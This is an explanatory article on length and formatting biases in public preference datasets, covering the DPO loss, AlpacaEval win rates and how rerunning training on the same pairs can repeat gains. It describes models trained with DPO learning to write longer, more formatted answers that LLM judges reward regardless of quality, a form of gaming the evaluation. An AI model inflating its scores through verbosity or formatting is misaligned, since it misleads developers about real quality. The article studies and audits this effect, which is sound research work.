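# Length and Style Biases That Return When Preference Optimisation Is Rerun on the Same Data

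## Preference pairs, DPO, reruns and judge-scored win rates

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of a chat model. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers to produce a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. In the preference stage, they take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjust the model to favour answers like the marked ones. People marked the better answers in the early datasets, but a stronger language model did this in many later ones.

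Several of these datasets are public, and researchers have trained on them repeatedly with different models and methods. They usually evaluate the results with an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers. The main metric is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline answer. Both the data and the judge can have length bias, a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies, and format bias, the same kind of preference for lists, bold text or emojis. If repeating the training on the same pairs produces the same gain in win rate, these biases may have caused it both times.

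### Chosen and rejected answers

A preference pair is a prompt stored with two answers, one marked *chosen* and the other *rejected*. In an invented example, the prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" One answer reads, "Yes. Cool it quickly, seal it in a bag and freeze it the same day. It keeps for about a month, and you should reheat it until it steams." The other stops at "the same day". A labeller picks the fuller answer, so the dataset stores it as *chosen* and the shorter one as *rejected*.

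The chosen answer has 29 words and the rejected one has 15. The labeller may have valued the advice on reheating, or the longer text may just have looked more thorough. The stored label is the same either way.

To learn from such labels, a training method needs some account of how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

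$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. "Reward" here means whatever makes labellers pick an answer. If labellers prefer longer answers, that preference is part of the reward, and the model has no separate term for it.

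### Direct Preference Optimisation

The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, now a standard method, which needs no separate reward model.

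The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved away from it. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

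In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which makes it expensive to estimate. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

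Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term is identical for both and drops out of the reward gap. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, and let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of an answer: how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair, with $y_w$ as the chosen answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one:

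$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The quantity $\beta\, h(y)$ is the implicit reward. It is positive if the answer has become more probable than under the reference model and negative if it has become less probable.

At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the chosen answer 148 times as probable (a log-ratio of 5) and the rejected answer 148 times less probable (a log-ratio of $-5$), so that the log-ratios differ by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is 1, the implied chance of preferring the chosen answer is 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same change in probabilities gives a reward gap of only 0.1, an implied chance of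 52% and a loss of 0.64.

A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move much further from the reference before the loss levels off. This is because the gradient weights each pair by $\sigma$ applied to the difference between the rejected answer's implicit reward and the chosen answer's (rejected minus chosen). The weight starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. In the example, it is 0.27 at the larger $\beta$ and still 0.48 at the smaller one. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, treat this weight as the "learning signal" of DPO and adjust $\beta$ during training to stop it from fading too fast.

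DPO scores answers relative to the reference model, so it matters where that model comes from. Ideally it is the SFT model that wrote the answers in the dataset, but people who reuse public data often cannot get that model. When it was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used the result as the reference.

DPO in this form does not sample new answers from the model during training. It can learn about preference only from the stored pairs, including any unintended patterns in them.

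### Three public datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for helpful and harmless). Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and picked one of two model-written replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* reply, so the reply to train towards is the one they didn't pick. The project gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness ones. Workers largely used their own idea of what "helpful" meant, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

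In the Reddit TL;DR summarisation dataset, each prompt is a forum post and the two answers are short summaries of it. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired labellers to compare summaries written by several models and by the people who had written the posts, and released 64,832 comparisons. Their labellers had closer supervision than Anthropic's and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The team was already concerned that length would affect judgments of quality, so they reduced its effect by keeping only posts whose human summary was between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

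In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4, rather than human annotators, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, and it included large and small models from the same family to try to keep one family's style from always coinciding with good answers.

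The four scored answers have to be converted into a preference pair, and most later work uses the conversion made by the team behind Zephyr, a 2023 chat model. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they took the answer with the highest GPT-4 score as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. The rejected answer may therefore be nearly as good as the chosen one or far worse. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives the size of this "binarised" version as 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. Other versions also circulate, so two papers that both "train on UltraFeedback" may have used different pairs. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), for instance, used one UltraFeedback-style file for a Llama model and another for a Gemma model.

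### Three kinds of rerun

A rerun is a new training run on the same released preference pairs. How much else stays the same varies a good deal.

| Kind of rerun | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Pairs, code, settings, starting model, loss | The random numbers that set the order of the data and any random initial weights |
| New implementation | Pairs, starting model, loss, published settings | The code, and any detail that the published recipe leaves out |
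| New starting model or loss | Pairs | The starting model, the loss or both, often with new settings |

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) has an example of the first kind, with one recipe run on four seeds. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) has an example of the second. It compares a new run of SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, with other methods' scores copied from the original SimPO paper.

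New implementations are harder to get right than they sound, partly because the win rate can depend on the learning rate, which sets how large a step each update takes. In runs from late 2024, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) compared two learning rates, one ten times the other, and the choice moved the win rate by 5 to 10 points. A new implementation with the wrong learning rate could easily miss a real improvement or appear to show one that isn't real.

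Qu and colleagues provide a good recent example of the third kind. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on the same example conversations, then trained each on binarised UltraFeedback with eleven different methods. In practice the kinds often mix. Zephyr and Tülu 2, both chat models from 2023, shared the UltraFeedback data and nearly identical DPO settings, but Interconnects' *RLHF progress* lists differences in the base model, the SFT data and the code. Agreement between two such runs covers a wider range of conditions than agreement between two seeds, but a disagreement is hard to attribute to any one of these differences.

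### AlpacaEval

Somebody then has to decide whether the new model is better, and in this line of work the answer very often comes from AlpacaEval. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out how it works. There are 805 fixed instructions. The tested model answers each one, and its answer goes up against a stored answer from a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads both in random order and gives a probability $f$ that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average:

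$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \frac{1}{805} \sum_{x} f(x).$$

The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and a small open model can come close to that. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* lists a raw win rate of 47.5% for Llama 3 8B Instruct after DPO. The first version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard compared answers with those of OpenAI's older, weaker text-davinci-003, while AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline.

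Randomising the order of the answers controls for a judge's preference for the first or second position. At first, the designers left length and style uncorrected because they had found similar biases in people on the data they examined. Dubois and colleagues later added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long.

AlpacaEval is still in use in late 2026. *AERO* (2026), from November, uses it as the primary external evaluation, and Qu and colleagues made it one of their two main tests in October. However, the setup now varies between papers, so their scores should not be ranked together. *PLC-DPO* (2026) used only the first 200 prompts to save money. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) kept the GPT-4 Turbo answers as the baseline but replaced the judge with GPT-4.1, and *Less Data,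 Better Alignment* went back to text-davinci-003 as the baseline.

The original judge is also being retired. The *alpaca eval* page for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, still lists gpt-4-1106-preview as the default, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives that model's shutdown date as 26 March 2026 in one table and 23 October 2026 in another. Both dates have passed. GPT-4.1, the obvious replacement, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI. It is now difficult to repeat an old AlpacaEval 2 measurement exactly, even for someone who still has the trained model.

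The choice of test can matter a lot. In Qu and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results, all eleven methods raised the raw win rate above the SFT model's, for both starting models. With Llama, the SFT model scored 3.7% and DPO 17.7%. Qu and colleagues also scored eight Llama 3 8B models released by the SimPO researchers on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All eight scored below their SFT starting point, which reached 26.4% against 16.3% for DPO. Qu and colleagues concluded that the updated set-up may not be comparable with earlier reports and left it out of their main results. That is fair, and the judge alone may not explain the reversal, since the prompts also differ from AlpacaEval's. Even so, the reversal is a reason for caution about counting eleven gains on one test as eleven separate confirmations.

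Interconnects raised a related worry in 2023. GPT-4 both rated the answers in UltraFeedback and judged the models trained on them, which could contaminate the evaluation in a way that is hard to measure. Length is the clearest example of a bias that the data and the judge might share, because *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that chosen answers are slightly longer on average even in the human-labelled HH-RLHF and TL;DR sets.

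A rerun uses the same preference pairs and usually the same judge. If both favour long or heavily formatted answers, each new run can train the model to produce them, and each new evaluation can reward them. Each rerun can then show the same rise in win rate, whether or not the answers have improved.

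## Length and formatting differences in released preference data

In most released datasets that researchers have measured, the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, by between a few per cent and about a fifth. Park and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in HH-RLHF and TL;DR. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured it in four other collections and also counted how many answers contained bold text, lists and other features. Each cell below gives the figure for chosen answers first.

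| Dataset | Labels from | Mean length | Bold (%) | List (%) | Emoji (%) | Exclamation mark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 79.6 / 75.7 tokens | – | – | – | – |
| TL;DR | People | 37.9 / 35.2 tokens | – | – | – | – |
| Chatbot Arena votes | People | 191.6 / 159.8 words | 7.6 / 4.5 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 0.7 / 0.6 | 18.5 / 15.8 |
| Binarised UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198.3 / 175.5 words | 3.2 / 2.6 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 22.5 / 24.0 |
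| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 167.3 / 140.0 words | 2.4 / 1.7 | 15.0 / 10.8 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 15.4 / 15.9 |
| AlpacaEval verdicts | GPT-4 | 325.4 / 239.4 words | 42.8 / 16.8 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 23.3 / 21.8 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for one. RLHFlow-Preference is a cleaned mixture of open datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval row pools the judge's verdicts on 258 tested models. It is included for comparison and is not training data.

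The first two rows are in tokens and the others in words, so their absolute lengths are not comparable and percentages are safer to use. (Park and colleagues' table gives no unit, but their formulas measure length in tokens.) The chosen answers are 5% longer than the rejected ones in HH-RLHF, 8% longer in TL;DR, 13% longer in binarised UltraFeedback and 20% longer in the Arena votes.

Even a percentage gap in length can mislead if lengths vary a lot. In HH-RLHF, the gap between chosen and rejected responses is about 4 tokens and the standard deviation is about 74, so the two length distributions almost coincide. TL;DR has a smaller gap in tokens, but its summaries are all short and the standard deviation is only about 14. Measured in standard deviations, the TL;DR gap is about four times as large as the HH-RLHF gap.

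In some datasets, the chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports chosen answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that in Skywork-Preference, a dataset for training reward models, the chosen answers are 12% shorter, at 2,057 tokens against 2,337.

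Zhang and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's formatting biases as less pronounced than those of the other sets. They suggest this is because the average of GPT-4's four content scores decided the label. Labellers for the other sets gave an overall preference directly. Most of the counts fit this explanation. The gap for bold text is half a percentage point, and the chosen answers contain slightly fewer exclamation marks and affirmative phrases such as "Sure" than the rejected ones. The exception is lists, where the gap of 6.6 points is nearly the same as the 7.2 in the Arena votes.

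### How the gaps arise

A labeller's preference for long answers is the obvious cause of length differences. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close to isolating this cause. The researchers labelled the same answers from small models in two ways, by always choosing the larger model's answer and by having GPT-4o choose. They then trained a model on each set of labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on the AlpacaEval prompts. Only the labels differed, so the likely reason is GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers.

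*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot arena, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may vote based on length, tone or formatting instead.

A length gap can also appear without any labeller. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took the prompts of olmo2-1b-prefmix, a preference dataset for a small open model, and generated new answers with pairs of models from the same family. They always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. The larger models usually wrote more, so the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs with Qwen3 4B against Qwen3 0.6B, and in 87% with Gemma 2 27B against 9B.

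But larger models do not always write more. In the same experiment, the larger Olmo 2 model's answer was longer in only 44% to 48% of pairs, depending on the models. When Curci and colleagues replaced Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 32B, which is eight times its size, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was longer stayed at 81% to 82%. A length gap in such data therefore reflects how much the two particular models tend to write, and is a poor measure of how much better one is than the other.

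When one model writes better and longer answers than another, the chosen answers will be longer on average than the rejected ones even if the labeller is indifferent to length. Suppose a strong model averages 220 words and a weak one 150, and the labeller prefers the strong model's answer 80% of the time for its content, regardless of length. The chosen answers then average $0.8 \times 220 + 0.2 \times 150 = 206$ words and the rejected ones 164, a gap of 42 words.

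Length and formatting gaps also depend on the rule that turns scores into pairs. In the first version of *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted 340,025 UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 61,135 in the binarised version of the dataset. Four answers per prompt can form six pairs, so the larger count is about what taking every pair and dropping ties would give. The length gap in the larger set is 47 words (202.6 against 155.5), about twice the 23 words in the binarised set. The gap for lists is also larger, at 10.9 points compared with 6.6.

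A plausible reason is that the lowest-scored answer is rejected more often when every pair is included. It is then the rejected answer in three of the six pairs, compared with a third of the pairs in the binarised version, which matches the best answer with a random other one. If the two middle answers are about equally long, the published averages imply that the lowest-scored answer has only about 100 words, while the other three have about 200 each. The difference between the two sets also weakens the explanation based on averaged content scores, because both appear to use the same GPT-4 ratings, yet one has a much wider gap for lists than the Arena votes.

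A rule that takes the *worst* answer as rejected should therefore widen the length gap further. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, adopted this rule after its updated GPT-judged data at first gave no improvement over an older dataset, probably because nearly all the answers were good. The developers then included answers from weak models in every set and took the lowest-scored one as rejected. The average benchmark score rose from 55.4 to 57.4. The greater contrast in quality helped, but it probably also increased the difference in length.

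### Auditing a dataset

Averages do not show how well length predicts the label. For that, one can count the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, and then ask how often a rule that always picks the longer answer would recover the label. The same works for any feature $f$, such as the number of words or the presence of a list. Curci and colleagues give the accuracy of such a rule as

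$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w) > f(y_l)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_w) = f(y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the two answers tie on the feature, the rule has to guess, so a tie counts as half right. A feature that carries no information about the label scores 50%.

Here are ten invented pairs.

| Pair | Chosen (words) | Rejected (words) | Longer answer | Which answer has a list |
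|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 140 | Chosen | Chosen |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | Chosen | Neither |
| 3 | 180 | 185 | Rejected | Both |
| 4 | 320 | 150 | Chosen | Chosen |
| 5 | 40 | 75 | Rejected | Neither |
| 6 | 130 | 110 | Chosen | Neither |
| 7 | 260 | 240 | Chosen | Both |
| 8 | 55 | 120 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 9 | 150 | 90 | Chosen | Chosen |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | Equal | Neither |

The chosen answer is longer in six of the ten pairs. A rule that picks the longer answer gets those six right and scores half a point for pair 10, so its accuracy is 65%. The mean lengths are 151 and 124 words, a gap of 27 words that drops to 11 without pair 4. An audit should therefore report the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, as well as the mean lengths.

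The rule that picks the answer with a list is right on pairs 1, 4 and 9, wrong on pair 8, and chooses at random on the other six, so its expected accuracy is 60%. On the four pairs where exactly one answer has a list, its accuracy is 75%. Both figures are useful because a rare feature always scores close to 50% on the whole dataset, even if it strongly correlates with the label where it occurs.

For features that are simply present or absent, the formula reduces to

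$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_w - p_l),$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the shares of chosen and rejected answers with the feature. In the ten pairs, half of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones have a list, which gives 60% again. The published percentages are therefore enough to audit the real datasets. Lists score 53.3% in binarised UltraFeedback and 53.6% in the Arena votes. Bold text scores only 51.5% in the Arena votes, but few answers there use it. Where exactly one answer does, that answer won at least 63% of the time. (The minimum is $7.6/(7.6+4.5)$, for the case where no pair has bold in both answers. Any overlap raises it.)

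Curci and colleagues derive the same expression for data from a fixed pair of models, with $p_w$ and $p_l$ as the rates at which each model uses the feature. If the larger model uses bold in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the rule is right 70% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower that accuracy.

Almost any two answers differ by a few words, so an audit may also need a threshold for length. *BA-DPO* (2026) applies one to MultiPref, a dataset that records each annotator's judgments separately. One answer is longer in 99.5% of comparisons, but the paper counts only those in which the longer answer has at least 1.5 times as many words. The longer answer won 73% of the judgments that met this threshold, which were 58.7% of the total. A rule that picks the longer answer in these cases and picks at random in the rest would be about 63.5%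 accurate over the whole dataset.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses two-by-two tables to show how often each suspect feature appeared in both answers, in neither, only in the chosen one or only in the rejected one across 2,500 Skywork examples. Some features were more common in the chosen answers. Skywork's chosen answers are shorter on average, so a dataset can lack the usual length gap and still have other surface regularities for a model to learn.

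Real preference datasets are usually large enough to distinguish a small bias from chance. In the ten pairs, random guessing would do as well as the length rule about a quarter of the time. UltraFeedback has 61,135 pairs, so the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, and its 53.3% for lists is too far from 50% to be explained by chance.

### What the audit leaves open

A high score for the longer-answer rule does not mean that the labeller was biased. In the earlier pair about freezing rice, the rule picks the preferred answer whether the labeller valued the extra advice or just the extra words.

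Length and list formatting also overlap in this dataset. In all four of the invented pairs where only one answer has a list, that answer is also the longer one. A labeller who cared only about length and one who cared only about lists would have agreed on all four. The two preferences can't be separated here because the dataset has no pairs in which the answer with the list is shorter.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) argues, following earlier work, that length bias is not well explained as a spurious correlation, since a longer answer may also contain more information. The researchers therefore use school maths questions, where a correct answer can be short or long, and check whether verbosity alone makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer, rather than requiring scores to be unaffected by length everywhere. This kind of test can identify a bias because it holds correctness fixed, which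 released datasets almost never do.

Another option is to score quality separately. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) used both pairwise preferences and a safety rubric to evaluate answers to clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference fell as scores on the safety-critical parts of the rubric rose. This is much stronger evidence of a length bias than a length gap alone, at least for medical safety.

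A dataset can score 50% overall and still contain formatting biases. Suppose the chosen answers use more bold text than the rejected ones in maths but less in coding, so that the rule scores 65% on maths and 35% on coding. With equal numbers of maths and coding examples, the overall score is 50%. Curci and colleagues point out that a model can still exploit both patterns, because the prompt indicates the type of task. An audit should therefore report a separate score for each type of prompt.

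Style features that are weak individually can also predict the chosen answer well when combined. Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier eleven style features, such as bold text and hash marks, but not length. They tested it on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For an Olmo 2 pair with almost no length gap, it reached an AUROC of 83%. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, and guessing gives 50%. For another pair of models it reached 100%, which means it ranked every chosen answer above every rejected one.

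### Length in recent open recipes

Developers of open models now discuss length bias openly, but they deal with it in different ways. *Tulu 3* (2024), the successor to Tülu 2, used GPT-4o as the judge and built its pairs in much the same way as binarised UltraFeedback. To counter length bias, it divided each answer's log-ratio in the training loss by the answer's number of tokens, instead of filtering the pairs.

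Curci and colleagues found a moderate preference for longer answers in olmo2-1b-prefmix, which also uses many models and an LLM judge. The chosen answer is longer in 55% of pairs, and the median difference is 64 characters, or roughly ten words.

*Olmo 3* describes preference data that combines GPT-judged pairs with pairs that always favour Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B. Before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Qwen pairs. The team attributes these gaps to judges preferring longer answers and larger models writing them.

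The developers filtered for length only in the ordinary chat and multi-turn subsets, where they limited the difference between the two answers to 100 tokens. They regarded extra length as useful for reasoning tasks but a nuisance in everyday conversation. They also tried several cutoffs, and accepted lower scores on some maths benchmarks to get more concise answers.

A cap like this limits the length gap within each pair, but it does not even out how often the chosen answer is the longer one. In the ten invented pairs, a cap of 100 words would remove only pair 4. The mean gap would fall from 27 words to 11, but the longer-answer rule would still be right 61% of the time, down from 65%. *Olmo 3* gives the cutoff and the gap before filtering. Readers would also want the share of remaining pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, to judge how much bias is left.

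Length bias is still an open problem for people who build preference datasets. In *Research in the Wild*, a July talk on turning preference research into working models, Geng and Lambert (2026) list it among the "unstudied data details" they ran into with Olmo 3. They also mention that SmolLM3, another open model, ended up with a similar preference-data setup. The *compar:IA* team released its French votes openly so that other researchers could study the biases and develop filters, which leaves the correction to whoever trains on the data.

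## How DPO turns a small length difference into much longer answers

The chosen answers in HH-RLHF and TL;DR are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When Park and colleagues trained models on these datasets with DPO, the models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and many fell well outside the datasets' usual range of lengths.

They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on example answers. They then ran DPO for one epoch (one pass through the data) with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, and sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts from each model. Answers got longer as $\beta$ got smaller.

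One of Park and colleagues' sample prompts ends with a user asking whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT model replies "No." The DPO model's reply is about 120 words long and mentions gas stations, a driver's manual on Amazon and plastic packaging. They picked this example to make a point, but it shows what the extra length can consist of.

A doubling is unusually large. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained six models on UltraFeedback and found much smaller increases. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *BA-DPO*, from this September, also report much smaller increases.

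| Source | Starting model | Preference data | Mean tokens before and after DPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Phi-2 (2.7B) | UltraFeedback | 252 → 276 | 9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, own SFT | UltraFeedback | 220 → 266 | 21% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | UltraFeedback | 452 → 487 | 8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, own SFT | UltraFeedback | 167 → 235 | 41% |
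| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 326 → 393 | 21% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2 7B, own SFT | UltraFeedback | 173 → 204 | 18% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 373 → 437 | 17% |
| Lu and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B SFT | UltraFeedback | 262 → 372 | 42% |
| *BA-DPO* | Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | MultiPref | 289 → 385 | 33% |
| *BA-DPO* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MultiPref | 310 → 378 | 22% |

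With some starting models, answers do not get longer at all. A stronger length bias in the data also does not always produce more growth. The labels in MultiPref favour longer answers much more strongly than those in HH-RLHF, yet answers grew by a third or less after training on MultiPref.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the Pythia 2.8B runs. On HH-RLHF, with $\beta = 0.05$, the DPO model's answers averaged 250 tokens under a limit of 256, so nearly all of them must have reached the limit. On TL;DR, with $\beta = 0.5$, the answers averaged 54 tokens, compared with 38 for the chosen summaries. The doubling may therefore occur mainly with small models, short training answers and a low $\beta$.

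### The margin as a sum over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio $h(y)$ in the DPO loss is therefore a sum as well. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$h(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. It equals $\beta$ times the difference between two such sums, one with $T_w$ terms for the chosen answer and one with $T_l$ terms for the rejected answer.

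Suppose that every token in both answers has the same log-ratio $c$. The margin is then

$$m = \beta\, c\, (T_w - T_l),$$

which depends on the lengths of the answers and not on their content. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.05$, which makes each token about 5% more probable. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, the margin is $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.474 from 0.693 at the start of training. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 300, the margin is $-0.5$ and the loss rises to 0.974.

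Lu and colleagues describe the first reward as overestimated and the second as underestimated. They argue that DPO itself, as well as the data, causes long answers. *Limite 1B*, a technical report from November 2026, describes a DPO loss that averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it, because the summed margin partly reflects length.

The single value $c$ is a simplification, because probabilities must sum to one and no model can make every possible answer more probable. A model can still favour long answers over short ones, for example by becoming less likely to stop at each point. The log-ratio is then $cT$ minus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so that term cancels out of the margin.

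The value of $c$ can also be negative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR and tracked the implicit rewards. When they fine-tuned on the chosen answers first, as is common, the rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell below zero during DPO, although the gap between them widened. They explain that the log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's own answers, equals minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. After fine-tuning, those answers resemble the chosen ones.

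With $c = -0.05$, the 300-token chosen answer has the lower implicit reward and the loss is 0.974. A longer chosen answer therefore has an "overestimated" reward only if $c$ is positive. Training pushes $c$ in the same direction whatever its sign, because raising $c$ always lowers the loss on pairs with a longer chosen answer and increases the loss on pairs with a shorter one.

### How a weak preference becomes a strong one

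Now consider a whole dataset in which every pair has one answer of 300 tokens and one of 200, and the chosen answer is the longer one in 55% of pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average loss is

$$0.55 \log\big(1 + e^{-10c}\big) + 0.45 \log\big(1 + e^{10c}\big).$$

This is lowest when $10c = \log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$, or $c \approx 0.02$. The loss at that point is 0.688, barely below the initial 0.693, because length only weakly predicts the labels. But a log-ratio of 0.02 per token adds up to 2 over 100 extra tokens, which makes the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times what it was in the reference model.

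This follows from the exact solution that DPO is based on, which divides the reward by $\beta$ before taking the exponential. The labellers' odds of preferring the longer answer are 55 to 45, and the solution raises them to the power $1/\beta$:

$$\left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx \begin{cases} 1.5 & \text{for } \beta = 0.5 \\ 7.4 & \text{for } \beta = 0.1 \\ 55 & \text{for } \beta = 0.05. \end{cases}$$

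A small length preference can therefore have a large effect, and Park and colleagues found that the effect is larger when $\beta$ is small. The effect also compounds if the model treats each further 100 tokens in the same way. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with 300 extra tokens would then gain a factor of about 400, which could easily lead the model to write longer answers than any in its training data.

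*BA-DPO* proves a general version of this rule for any feature that annotators favour, and tests it with a bias of known size. The researchers signed every UltraFeedback answer with a first name and simulated sixty annotators who tended to favour women's names. Between two equally good answers, an annotator with the average bias would pick the one signed with a woman's name about 73% of the time. DPO raised the share of women's names in the model's signatures from about half in the reference model to about 96%.

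The formula describes the end point of training when there is nothing to learn except length. Real runs usually stop after one to three epochs, and the model also learns about content, which is probably why most of the increases in the table are modest.

### Training only on longer or shorter chosen answers

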